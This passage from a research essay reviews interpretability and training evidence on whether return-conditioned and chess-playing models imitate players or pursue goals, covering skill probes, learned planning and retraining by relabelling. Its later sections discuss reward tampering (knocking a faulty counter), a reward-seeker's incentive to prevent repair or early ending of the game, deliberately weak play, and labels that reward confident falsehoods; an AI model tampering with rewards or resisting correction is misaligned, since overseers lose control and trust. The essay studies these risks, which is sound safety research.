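A network could more easily imitate players of different skill if it could tell how good they were. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) looked for this ability in two small language models, with 25 million and 50 million parameters, that received neither a target return nor a player's rating. Karvonen trained them only to predict the next character in the written moves of 16 million human games.

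Karvonen trained a linear probe on the network's internal values between turns 25 and 35 to distinguish chess players with Elo skill ratings below 1550 from those rated above 2050. On the larger model, the probe was right 90.5% of the time. A probe on the same network with random weights reached 69.3%, so some of this accuracy doesn't depend on a learned estimate of skill, but training clearly added one.

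To test whether the network uses this estimate, Karvonen averaged its internal values over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. Adding the resulting "skill vector" to the running vector should make the model play better, and subtracting it should make the model play worse. The table shows how often the models beat the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish, with draws counted as half a win. Some games started from the usual position and others after 20 random moves.

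| Model and starting position | Unaltered | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Smaller model, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Larger model, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller model, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The games that began with 20 random moves are the most useful for distinguishing an imitator from a player trying to win. Random moves look like very weak play, and the skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill. An imitator would then predict more bad moves, while a player trying to win might be in a worse position but would have no reason to play worse because of a strange opening. When Karvonen raised the model's estimate of skill, the larger model won about 2.6 times as often from the same kind of start.

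This resembles MemoryDT's apparent drift towards the more random player after a forced detour, but here Karvonen measured the effect and partly reversed it. The skill vector may contain more than skill, since strong and weak players tend to reach different positions. Making the model weaker is less informative than making it stronger, because almost any damage to a network could lower its win rate, though Karvonen found that the altered models still made legal moves more than 98% of the time.

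Other networks represent different facts about the player they are predicting. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a transformer trained on goal-directed behaviour in a grid world, without goal labels. Linear probes could partly identify the player's current subgoal, and their accuracy rose from about 30% to 50% around the middle of the network. Representing a goal can therefore help a network predict someone else's actions.

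### Chess models that receive a rating

Two recent studies examine models that receive the player's rating as an input, much as a Decision Transformer receives a target return. The rating describes the player, not the result of the game, so requesting a low rating means explicitly requesting a weak player.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a transformer that predicts human chess moves at 11 skill levels. They collected over a million positions in which the model predicts a blunder at the lowest level and the best move at higher levels. They wanted to know whether the low rating removes the relevant chess knowledge from the network's internal values or changes how the network uses it.

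Researchers trained probes on Maia-2 to detect 172 facts about the chess board, such as threats to particular pieces. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy barely changed with the player rating given to the model. Probes trained at one rating also worked at the others. So when Maia-2 predicts that a weak player will overlook a threat, the threat can usually still be detected inside the network.

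Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which converts internal values into moves, with a separate version for each type of position. In the lowest rating band, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8% on positions that the layer hadn't seen in training. The retraining might have taught the layer how to handle low ratings, so they repeated it using internal values from the highest rating only. The share was still 80.0%. Strengthening internal features related to the threat raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they strengthened randomly chosen features.

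These results make it unlikely that the network plays at a low rating because it has temporarily lost its understanding of the board. Jiao and colleagues note that the final layer, where they intervened, receives no rating of its own, so the normal adjustment for skill must at least begin earlier. They also note that their 172 facts cover only the current position, not long-term plans, and that their results don't show deliberate concealment of ability.

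Retained knowledge is compatible with both the imitation and target readings. A network that predicts both strong and weak players needs to recognise a threat to predict who will respond to it. A network deliberately aiming for a low score would also need to recognise the threat. The imitation reading is more natural for Maia-2 because it is trained to reproduce human mistakes and never receives a score to aim for.

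Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, investigated where the rating has its effect in Maia-3, a later model with eight layers of 16 heads. Litman removed every head in turn at 19 ratings between 700 and 2500, and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. If $m_\ell$ is the total change from removing heads in layer $\ell$ one at a time, the average depth of the computation is

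$$\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}.$$

For example, if only layers 2 and 6 matter and they matter equally, the average is 4. If layer 6 matters three times as much as layer 2, the average is 5.

Litman concentrated on forks, moves that attack two pieces at once. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth for forks increased at every step, by a total of 0.52 to 0.88 layers depending on the piece. One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount at every rating, while two heads in later layers contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at the highest rating as at the lowest. Litman concludes that the model is probably adding specialised computations to a shared basic one rather than switching to an entirely different circuit.

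Maia-3 therefore seems to contain shared mechanisms that the rating strengthens or weakens. This is evidence against a literal picture of a simulator as a collection of separate players from which the input selects one. But an imitator could easily use shared mechanisms, since human players at different levels have much in common.

Deeper computation doesn't necessarily mean looking further ahead, since the shift in depth was similar for puzzles with checkmate in one, two or three moves. The shift also occurred for blunders, which became less probable as the rating rose, so it can't simply reflect growing confidence in a move. Litman used one model size for the main results, but early checks on a smaller and a larger version were consistent with them.

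### A skill estimate, but no comparison of returns

The imitation reading predicts that a network will represent the skill of the player it is imitating and update that estimate from the history. Karvonen found a variable representing skill and showed that changing it changes the play. This is the clearest internal evidence for any of the three readings, but it comes from a model without a target return. In a Decision Transformer, the requested return already provides information about skill, so inferring it from the history is less useful.

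In MemoryDT, Bloom found an attention head that connects actions to earlier actions, and suggested that it might help the network identify which version of the player it was imitating. MemoryDT would be a good place to test this because its training data record whether each episode came from the steadier or the more random version. Researchers could train a probe to distinguish the two, then alter the model's estimate of the version after a forced detour and see whether the model returns to steady play.

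The target reading, by contrast, requires the network to represent the return it expects from an action, compare this with the requested return, and choose its action based on the difference between the two. Pei and colleagues' Doctor model makes this kind of comparison, but they wrote it into the program that selects among the network's proposals. None of the studies of return-conditioned networks described above found such a comparison inside the network.

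*From Actions to Understanding* (2026) trains probes to classify each step of a language-model agent's work as belonging to success or failure, and researchers could use a similar method to look for expected returns in a Decision Transformer. Finding one would not be enough to establish the target reading, because an imitator might also represent how well an episode is going to help predict what the player will do next. The target reading requires evidence that changing this representation alters the action in a way that depends on the requested return.

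Researchers have not found a comparison so far, but this is weak evidence that none exists. Bloom's two games give a reward only at the end, so a network has no running total to manage and can do fairly well by sorting targets into success and failure. A comparison would be more useful in Atari games and robot tasks, where rewards accumulate, but researchers have mostly examined those models through their attention patterns. *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (2024) also relies on attention patterns, and notes that there are fewer tools for understanding Decision Transformers than for language models.

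The small size of Bloom and Bailey's model is a further limitation. A commenter doubted whether studying it could reveal much about AI alignment, and Bloom and Bailey warn against generalising from one model. The chess results come from networks with tens of millions of parameters and from far more varied positions, so they are more likely to apply elsewhere. But they cover only one game, and the networks were trained to predict players whose skill varies widely. A Decision Transformer trained on a single competent policy would be much less likely to develop an estimate of skill, because skill would vary little in its training data.

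## What internal evidence would show planning towards a goal?

A network that earns the return a user requests may be following habits, such as "turn when the goal square is ahead", or it may be planning, which means working out where possible moves lead and choosing between them. Four findings together would make a good case for planning towards a goal: the network represents future outcomes, models the results of its actions, compares options, and has a goal variable that redirects its behaviour when researchers edit it. Researchers have found examples of each in networks that solve games and mazes, though none of these networks receives a target return.

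### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a program that searches possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. The network receives a single position and gives every legal move a probability, so any looking ahead has to happen inside its 15 layers. It keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares and updates it at each layer, which makes it easier to locate information about a particular move.

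They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solves but a weaker version of the network does not. In many of these, the right move is a sacrifice that makes sense only because of the moves that follow. For each puzzle, they found a small change to the position that greatly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced its internal values with those from the changed position, one square at a time.

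In each puzzle, the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. Copying the values in layer 10 for the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the square where the first move lands, the other square with the largest effect in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55. A probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

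This is strong evidence that the network represents a later move and uses it to choose the current one. It doesn't show that the network compares alternatives, because Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that Leela also considers several sequences of moves and can process board states up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead varies greatly between positions.

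Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these tests on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to find out whether the look-ahead fails there or something else overrides it. It concludes that learned priors, the network's general preferences about moves, override it.

### A map of the maze

A planner also needs to know what each action leads to. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* examines transformers that learned to predict the route through small mazes. Their input lists the connections between neighbouring cells, then the start and end cells. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a transformer's internal values as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In one transformer, each connection had its own feature.

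Switching on the feature for a connection that didn't exist could make this transformer output a route through the wall. A second transformer represented each connection with two features, one specific to that connection and one shared by all connections. Switching on only the specific feature worked in 35% of cases. Adding connections generally worked better than removing them.

So these networks use their internal maps to choose a route. The experiment can't show that they compare routes, because each maze has only one path from start to end that doesn't double back.

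### Competing plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. Two groups studied networks that learned the game through reinforcement learning and had no built-in simulator for trying out moves.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. The predictions for all the squares together form a plan. In some levels, the decoded plan began with an obvious but blocked route and then switched to a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became better predictors of its later moves.

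To test whether the network uses these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. If $g_{x,y}$ is the network's internal vector for a square and $w_k$ is the probe's vector for a label such as "right" or "never", the edit is

$$g_{x,y} \leftarrow g_{x,y} + w_k .$$

They added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. After edits to the third layer, the player walked the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. Edits to a box's route in the same layer worked in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random vectors. Box edits to the first layer were less effective, working in 56.2% of cases, compared with 31.5% for random vectors.

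Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of how such a network builds its plans. The network's channels are grids of values that match the board. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means a box or the player will move right from there. Small patterns of weights extend the planned paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. These patterns therefore encode how a move changes a position, which is part of a model of the game.

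An obstacle produces a negative value, which spreads back along the path and erases its last few steps so another path can develop. When two paths conflict, the one with stronger values suppresses the other. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%.

This is the clearest example here of a network choosing between plans. But the network follows the stronger path, and a path's strength isn't necessarily an estimate of its reward. A return-conditioned model that pursued its target would need something closer to a reward estimate, because when asked for 4 coins it would have to reject a good route that earns 7.

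### Moving the cheese from inside

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network trained by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Across about 5,000 mazes, three measures of distance predicted where it would go with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

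About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels track the position of the cheese. When the researchers set one of the 32,768 values at that stage to a high number, choosing a value in one of these channels, the network often headed for the corresponding part of the maze, though some places were hard to steer it to. They also replaced the values in all 11 channels with values from a different maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the key junction in 40% of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than any of these edits, so other parts of the network must also track it.

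Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representing a goal, but their edits may instead change the network's representation of where the cheese is. In that case, the cheese would still be the goal, and the network would head to the wrong place to reach it. To edit a goal, researchers would have to change what the network heads for without changing its representation of where things are.

Return-conditioned models are well suited to testing for planning because the target return is separate from the state. Researchers could alter the network's internal representation of the target after it has processed the scene, then check whether it takes a route that earns the new return. The best evidence would come from combinations of scene and target that never occurred in training, because the network couldn't have memorised a response to them.

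### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour and internal representations together. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, to reach a goal square on a grid in as few steps as possible. At each step, the model received the whole grid as text, reasoned in words and chose one move.

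About 97% of the model's moves were optimal in the smallest grids and 79% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so it wasn't relying on a particular layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

The model also went for keys it didn't need. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two paths were equally short and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. If so, some of its behaviour came from what people usually do in games rather than from the goal in its instructions.

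They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal values. The best probe identified about 70% of the cells correctly and usually placed the player and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were suboptimal in the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map. The researchers take this as a sign that many mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

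The idea is useful, but the evidence for it is limited. In open areas, two of the four moves are often optimal, so a mistaken move can easily fit an inaccurate map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed map, averaging about 87% compared with 82.5%. Of the moves that were wrong on the reconstructed map, between 61% and 87% were right on the real grid, depending on its size, so the probes probably missed information that the model used. The fit improved when the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the player and the goal, but more candidates also make it easier to find one that fits.

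Another decoder predicted the next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 66.5% of the time using internal values recorded after the model had reasoned, up from 41.5% using values from before reasoning. The earlier values were more informative about longer plans, with the decoder getting the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because a route often continues in the same direction for several squares.

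Finally, Arghal and colleagues moved the player or the goal to create a second grid with a different correct move, and copied internal values between runs on the two grids. Copying values at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying them at every layer did, for either the tokens that describe the grid or the token just before the answer. But replacing every layer's values for the grid is almost the same as giving the model a different grid. The study therefore shows that information about the map and the next moves is present in the model, but not which of the decoded information the model uses. The Sokoban edits are much stronger evidence of what a model uses.

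### Simulating a planner may require planning

Leela's network learned to look ahead by imitating an earlier version of the engine. It was trained to predict the results of that version's searches through possible moves. The maze transformers also learned by prediction, using examples of correct routes, but the Sokoban networks learned through reinforcement learning. Planning and its components can therefore develop under either kind of training, so finding them in a return-conditioned model wouldn't show whether it was imitating or pursuing a goal.

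We would expect this if the recorded players planned. Predicting such players in unfamiliar positions may require some of the same calculation, as in the earlier argument for calling these models agents. A chess commentator may likewise have to find the winning line to predict a grandmaster's next move, whichever player the commentator supports. The commentator can therefore work out a plan for achieving the grandmaster's goal without sharing that goal.

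A simulator may still plan less than the players it imitates. It can predict many good moves from familiar patterns, and it may lack the capacity to reproduce a strong player's reasoning.

A return-conditioned model might learn to plan even from data generated without planning. In the shortest-path task described earlier, Chen and colleagues trained their model on random walks. To predict a random walker's move from the return, a network has to estimate how likely each move was to lead to that return. Their task used one fixed graph, so the network could memorise many of these likelihoods. If every episode had a new graph, the network would have to work out where the moves led.

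A plan in that network couldn't belong to a recorded player, because the players had no goal. It could be part of predicting which moves went with the requested return, or part of trying to achieve that return, and we couldn't tell which just by finding the plan.

### Three comparisons that could help

Researchers could learn more by comparing networks that differ in only one respect. A good setting would be a game with new mazes in every episode and several routes that earn different numbers of coins. Researchers could train probes to detect the route a network is about to take and the number of coins it predicts for each alternative, then edit these representations to see whether the network uses them. The table shows which results would favour each reading.

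| Comparison | Favours imitation | Favours pursuit of the target | Favours pursuit of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same network at high and low targets | At a low target, plans become short or erratic, like those of low scorers | Plans are equally orderly at both targets but lead to different totals | The best-paying route stays the preferred plan, and a low target only suppresses it at a late stage |
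| The network and a behaviour-cloned twin without return tokens | Both contain similar plans and the same general preference for coins | Only the return-conditioned network compares each route's total with the request | Only the return-conditioned network prefers coins more than the recorded players did, even at low targets |
| The network and a policy trained by reinforcement learning | The network has a similar map, but repeats the recorded players' common mistakes | Both compare totals, but the return-conditioned network selects the requested one | Both compare totals and select the largest |

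Researchers have run parts of the comparison between high and low targets. Bloom and Bailey edited MemoryDT's representation of the starting object under both kinds of target, and Jiao, Litman and their colleagues compared chess models at different player ratings. None of these studies decoded both a complete plan and the return expected from each option.

Editing an expected return would be especially informative. Suppose the network represents a route as earning 2 coins, and researchers change this to 7. With a target of 2, a target-seeker should abandon the route, while a reward-seeker should find it more attractive. An imitator might also abandon it, since players who finished with 2 coins wouldn't have taken a route that earns 7. Adding luck to the game would help distinguish the imitator from the target-seeker, as it does in the three-button game.

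Chen et al. and Pei et al. compared the scores of return-conditioned and behaviour-cloned models, but not their internal plans. An internal comparison could help explain Bloom's gridworld model, which leans towards the goal square before the target has any influence. A twin that received no rewards or returns could acquire this preference only from the players' behaviour. If it leaned towards the goal just as strongly, a desire for reward would not be needed to explain the original's preference.

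The twin would be most useful if the data came from random players, because it would then have no planned behaviour to predict. Any planning found only in the return-conditioned network would have to come from its use of returns. That planning could not have been copied from the players, but the network might still use it only to make predictions.

Bloom's two games already provide what is needed for the comparison with reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learners produced the training data. The analyses in the previous section examined only the networks trained on that data. Comparing them with the reinforcement learners would be a start, but any similarity could result from copying. It would be better to train the return-conditioned network on random play and the reinforcement learner separately on the same game, using the same architecture for both.

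Researchers would also have to check that the reinforcement learner pursues reward, since training on reward doesn't guarantee this. The cheese-seeking network, for example, sometimes went to an empty corner. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, studied VPT, a Minecraft model trained first on human play and then through reinforcement learning. They gave it an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore, which was worth 20 times as much reward as the tree. In two runs, it chose the tree once and the ore once. Two runs are too few to show how often it would choose the tree, but a policy that often did so would be a poor standard for recognising reward-seeking in another network.

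## Does further training turn a simulator into an agent, and what depends on the answer?

Most of the models in the earlier sections learned only from records that other players had produced. Training can also continue, with the model playing new games and learning from its own records. The loss can stay the same, in which case the model is still an imitator but increasingly imitates earlier versions of itself.

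### Learning from one's own successes

Suppose a model chooses between action A, which succeeds 90% of the time, and action B, which succeeds 50% of the time. It starts by choosing each equally often. In 1,000 games, A produces about 450 successes and B about 250. If the trainers keep only the successes and fit a new model to them, it chooses A with odds of 450 to 250, or 1.8 to 1. The new model then plays another 1,000 games, and the trainers repeat the process. Each round multiplies the odds by

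$$\frac{0.9}{0.5}=1.8 .$$

After ten rounds, the odds of choosing A are $1.8^{10}$, or about 357 to 1, so the model chooses A 99.7% of the time. If it were conditioned on success only once, it would choose A 64% of the time.

The original players' habits fade over repeated rounds. If only 1 in 100 of them chose A, a model that copied their successes once would choose A less than 2% of the time, but by the eighth round it would choose A more often than B. The test from the section on luck, which tells an imitator from an agent by changing how often the recorded players choose each action, therefore stops working after enough rounds, because the model settles on A whatever the players preferred. But if none of the players ever chose A, the model won't either, because multiplying odds of zero by 1.8 still gives zero.

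Retraining on successes favours the action most likely to hit the target, even if another action has a higher average return. Suppose success means getting exactly 5 coins, and that A loses 95 coins when it fails while B pays nothing. A then averages −5 coins and B averages 2.5, but the process still converges on A. This matches an agent that cares only about getting exactly 5 coins and treats all misses as equally bad. It doesn't match the reward reading, because A has the lower average return, or the target reading as defined earlier, because A misses the target by more on average (10 coins, compared with 2.5 for B).

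Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, point out that keeping only the runs that met the requested goal makes the procedure equivalent to reward-weighted regression. This older method also fits each new policy to the previous policy's runs, but weights each run by its return. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, this weighting removes the failures. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, prove that the method reaches the best possible policy if the model can represent any policy exactly.

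The trainers' choice of weights therefore determines what the model comes to favour. In the coin example, they could add 95 to every payoff, so that none is negative, and use the sums as weights. The average weight would then be 90 for A and 97.5 for B, so each round would multiply the odds in favour of B by about 1.08. The model would still be trained by imitation in every round, but it would slowly converge on the action with the highest average return.

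### Relabelling the failures

Upside-down reinforcement learning and related methods usually keep failed runs as training data. They relabel each run with the return it achieved, so a run that earned 4 coins after a request for 7 becomes an example of how to earn 4.

If the user asks for success every time, relabelling leaves the rule of 1.8 intact, because the failed runs affect only what the model learns to do when asked to fail. But those failures now come from a model that was asked to succeed, and it has been choosing A more and more often. The odds of A for a request to fail are therefore the previous round's odds for a request to succeed, multiplied by 0.1/0.5, the ratio of the two failure rates. If each round uses only the latest runs, the model chooses A this often:

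| Rounds of retraining | Asked to succeed | Asked to fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 17% |
| 4 | 91% | 54% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 97.5% |

After ten rounds, a model conditioned on failure nearly always chooses A, the action that succeeds nine times in ten. It is still reproducing the failures in its data correctly, and almost all of them now come from games in which the player chose A. An observer would probably conclude, mistakenly, that the model has the goal of succeeding and is ignoring the condition.

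Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022) did something similar with a real system in *Online Decision Transformer*, where they continued training a Decision Transformer on its own play. They first filled a store with the best episodes from the original dataset. In each round, the model plays one episode with a target of about twice an expert's return. The program relabels the episode with the return it earned, puts it in the store in place of the oldest one, and trains the network on the store for 300 updates. Training still maximises the probability of the recorded actions, with a constraint that keeps the policy random enough to explore.

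On one dataset from the Hopper robot, 200,000 steps of this training raised the average score from 67 to 98. In a maze with a four-legged robot, the score rose from 53 to 88.5, while the HalfCheetah robot's score hardly changed. Without relabelling, the Hopper model soon stopped improving.

Before the extra training, the Hopper model's return rose with the target until the target reached about 0.85 on the scale Zheng and colleagues used. Afterwards the return levelled off at a target of about 0.1, so nearly every target produced a high return. They suggest that the model had moved from a wide range of policies towards a single one. According to their analysis of the loss, this happens because the model acts on one very high target, earns various lower returns, and then learns to repeat the same actions when it receives those lower returns as targets.

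The earlier section on calibration treated good play at a low target as evidence of reward-seeking. This evidence is much weaker for a model with this history, because the model may play well at every target simply because its recent data contain hardly any bad play to imitate.

### When retraining makes the model worse

Relabelling causes a different problem when users ask for several goals. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates it with two actions and two places. One action leads to the first place 60% of the time and to the second 40% of the time, and the other action does the reverse. Users ask for the two places equally often. The best policy always chooses the action more likely to reach the requested place, and succeeds 60% of the time.

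Suppose the model already has this policy and plays 200 games, 100 for each request. Of the 100 games that end in the first place, 60 began with the matching action. The other 40 began with the wrong one, because the model was trying to reach the second place and missed. After relabelling, all 100 are examples of how to reach the first place. The retrained model therefore chooses the matching action only 60% of the time, and its success rate falls to

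$$0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52 .$$

More rounds don't help, because the calculation gives the same policy every time. Starting from random play also leads to 0.52. If the trainers had kept only the runs that reached the requested place, training would have preserved the best policy, and a model starting from random play would have approached it, with its odds growing by a factor of 1.5 each round.

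Retraining doesn't steadily turn every return-conditioned model into a competent agent. In this game, a system that already looked competent got worse because it was retrained on lucky outcomes as if they were examples of skill. The gambling task showed the same failure to separate luck from skill, without retraining.

The 2025 analysis by Štrupl and colleagues covers the method more generally, including a simplified version of the Online Decision Transformer. They prove that repeated retraining converges on the best policy in a deterministic world. They also prove that after any fixed number of rounds, the chance of meeting the request is close to the best possible if the world is close enough to deterministic. For unlimited rounds, they prove this only under extra conditions, such as having a single best policy, or for a variant that mixes some random action into the policy at every round.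 In some worlds with more randomness, a tiny change in the probabilities can greatly change how often the trained model meets requests.

These results assume unlimited data, a perfect fit and a finite number of states. "Best" also means most likely to meet the request, so the theorems don't establish whether the request was sensible. Štrupl and colleagues describe a case where high returns are rare even with perfect play, and attempts to get them often lead to dead ends. A method that takes its requests from the best runs so far can then end up with a low average return, even though moderate returns were easy to get.

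### Training directly on reward

Trainers can also drop imitation after the first stage. Luo and Zhu (2026), in *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients*, take a Decision Transformer that has already learned from recorded data and continue with ordinary reinforcement learning. Their main method adapts GRPO, an algorithm that developers use to train language models. The program returns the game to a chosen position, lets the model continue several times from there, and compares the rewards $r_i$ of these attempts:

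$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)} .$$

Four attempts that earn 2, 4, 4 and 6 coins get scores of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the actions in the last attempt more probable and those in the first less probable.

Luo and Zhu had to remove relabelling, which changes the target after the network has acted, for this training to work. The algorithm compares the probability the new network gives an action with the probability the old network gave that action when choosing it. If the old network chose the action with a target of 7,200 and relabelling changes the target to 3,000, the comparison no longer uses the probability with which the old network chose the action. With relabelling, their Hopper model improved for a while and then collapsed, and the model controlling a simulated hand never learned to open a door.

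The table gives average scores on a scale where 100 usually represents expert performance. ODT+TD3 is an earlier method that adds a small amount of reward-based training to the Online Decision Transformer.

| Tasks | Decision Transformer, no further training | Online Decision Transformer | ODT+TD3 | GRPO version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, data from random play | 12.7 | 20.1 | 82.3 | 106.7 |
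| Robots, data of medium quality | 59.9 | 85.1 | 111.2 | 129.6 |
| Simulated hand | 13.6 | 8.1 | 97.9 | 109.2 |
| Robot in a maze | 57.5 | 76.5 | 99.5 | 96.9 |

The comparison isn't quite even, because the GRPO version used several to tens of times as much play in the environment, though far fewer updates to the network. Even so, in the first row, the model that started from random play barely improved by imitating its own relabelled runs, while training on reward took it past expert level.

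Luo and Zhu cite an explanation from Yan and colleagues (2024). Imitation teaches a network how its action should change when the target return changes, but to improve, the network needs to learn how the return changes when its action changes. A model trained on poor play may have learned the first relationship quite well but have almost no information about the second.

This training also removes one of janus's reasons for calling a predictor a simulator, which was that its predictions don't affect the data it learns from. Here, an action becomes more probable because of what happened after the network took it. The target is still an input, but the loss doesn't penalise earning more than the target, so it could become a constant with no effect on behaviour. That makes it more plausible that the network pursues reward than it was for the original Decision Transformer. But the network could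 still be following habits that happened to earn reward in training, as the maze network did when it went to an empty corner instead of the cheese.

### Language models with quality labels

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used the same idea to control what language models write. An automatic scorer rated passages of training text, for example by how offensive they were. The researchers put a marker for "good" or "bad" before each passage and trained the model to predict the text as usual. When given the "good" marker, the model produced up to ten times less undesirable text than an ordinary model and did about as well on standard tests of ability.

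*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) combines labels with retraining, and replaces the marker with written comments on the model's answers. The model learns to predict an answer from the question and the comment the answer received. Users then supply a favourable comment with their question. In a further stage, the model writes answers conditioned on favourable comments, receives new comments on them, and trains on the results. This form of hindsight relabelling, which uses words instead of numbers, performed about as well as GRPO on tests of mathematics and reasoning.

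The robot model *π∗0.6* also trains on labelled records of its own attempts. Physical Intelligence reports that this training more than doubled the rate at which the robot completed some of its hardest tasks, and roughly halved its failures.

A request can be ambiguous when a single label combines several qualities. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* gives the example of a score that adds niceness to correctness. A request for a high total could produce an answer that is very nice but wrong, or one that is correct but rude. With a separate label for each quality, the user can ask for both, and the model has to learn the difference between them to predict its training data. The essay also notes that GPT-4's stated probabilities became less accurate after developers trained it on human feedback. It treats this as an unwanted side effect and doesn't claim that it shows goal-seeking.

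Labels can also be wrong. If the scorer rates confident falsehoods too highly, a model that perfectly imitates text labelled "good" will produce confident falsehoods, even if it has no goal of deceiving the scorer.

### Corrupted rewards and extreme targets

If the imitation reading is right, the main danger comes from what the data contain and which part of the data a request selects. Suppose a game without luck normally pays at most 10 coins, but in 4 of 10,000 recorded episodes the player knocked the machine and the counter jumped to 100. A perfectly fitted model never copies those episodes when its target is 10, but it knocks the machine every time when its target is 100, because every player who got 100 did so. A user could easily request this behaviour by accident, since researchers often set the target near the highest return in the dataset.

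A reward-seeking network that understood the fault in the counter would have an incentive to knock the machine whatever target it was given. Deleting the four episodes would protect against an imitator, but a reward-seeker might discover the fault for itself. It might also have reason to stop anyone from repairing the counter or ending the game early, because either would reduce its reward. A target-seeker has no use for 100 coins when asked for 10, but it might knock the machine if that were the easiest way to reach the requested number.

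Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposes a way to limit the danger of extreme choices. A quantilizer starts with a range of ordinary behaviour, ranks the options by how useful they should be, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. No option becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was before. For any harm or cost that is never negative, this gives

$$\text{expected cost}\le\frac1q\times\text{expected cost of ordinary behaviour}.$$

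In the game with the faulty counter, the top 1% of episodes contains 100 episodes, of which 4 are corrupted. Picking from these at random raises the chance of knocking the machine from 0.04% to 4%, the largest increase possible for $q=0.01$. A maximiser would always choose a corrupted episode.

In a game without luck, a perfect imitator has a similar guarantee. If a fraction $c$ of the recorded episodes earned the requested return, requesting it makes no episode more than $1/c$ times as likely as it was in the recordings. Common returns are therefore fairly safe to request, but requesting a rare return can make rare behaviour much more likely. Only 1 episode in 2,500 earned 100 coins, so requesting 100 coins could make an episode up to 2,500 times as likely, which makes the guarantee worthless for that request. The guarantee also doesn't cover a return that no recorded episode earned, or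 a network that has goals of its own.

Retraining weakens the protection further. If the trainers keep the top half of the runs in each round, the limit doubles each time and reaches 1,024 after ten rounds. In the same game, the share of corrupted runs would by then have grown from 0.04% to 41%, and it would reach 100% after twelve rounds. Together, rounds that each look cautious come close to maximising the reading on the counter.

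### Asking for more than people can do

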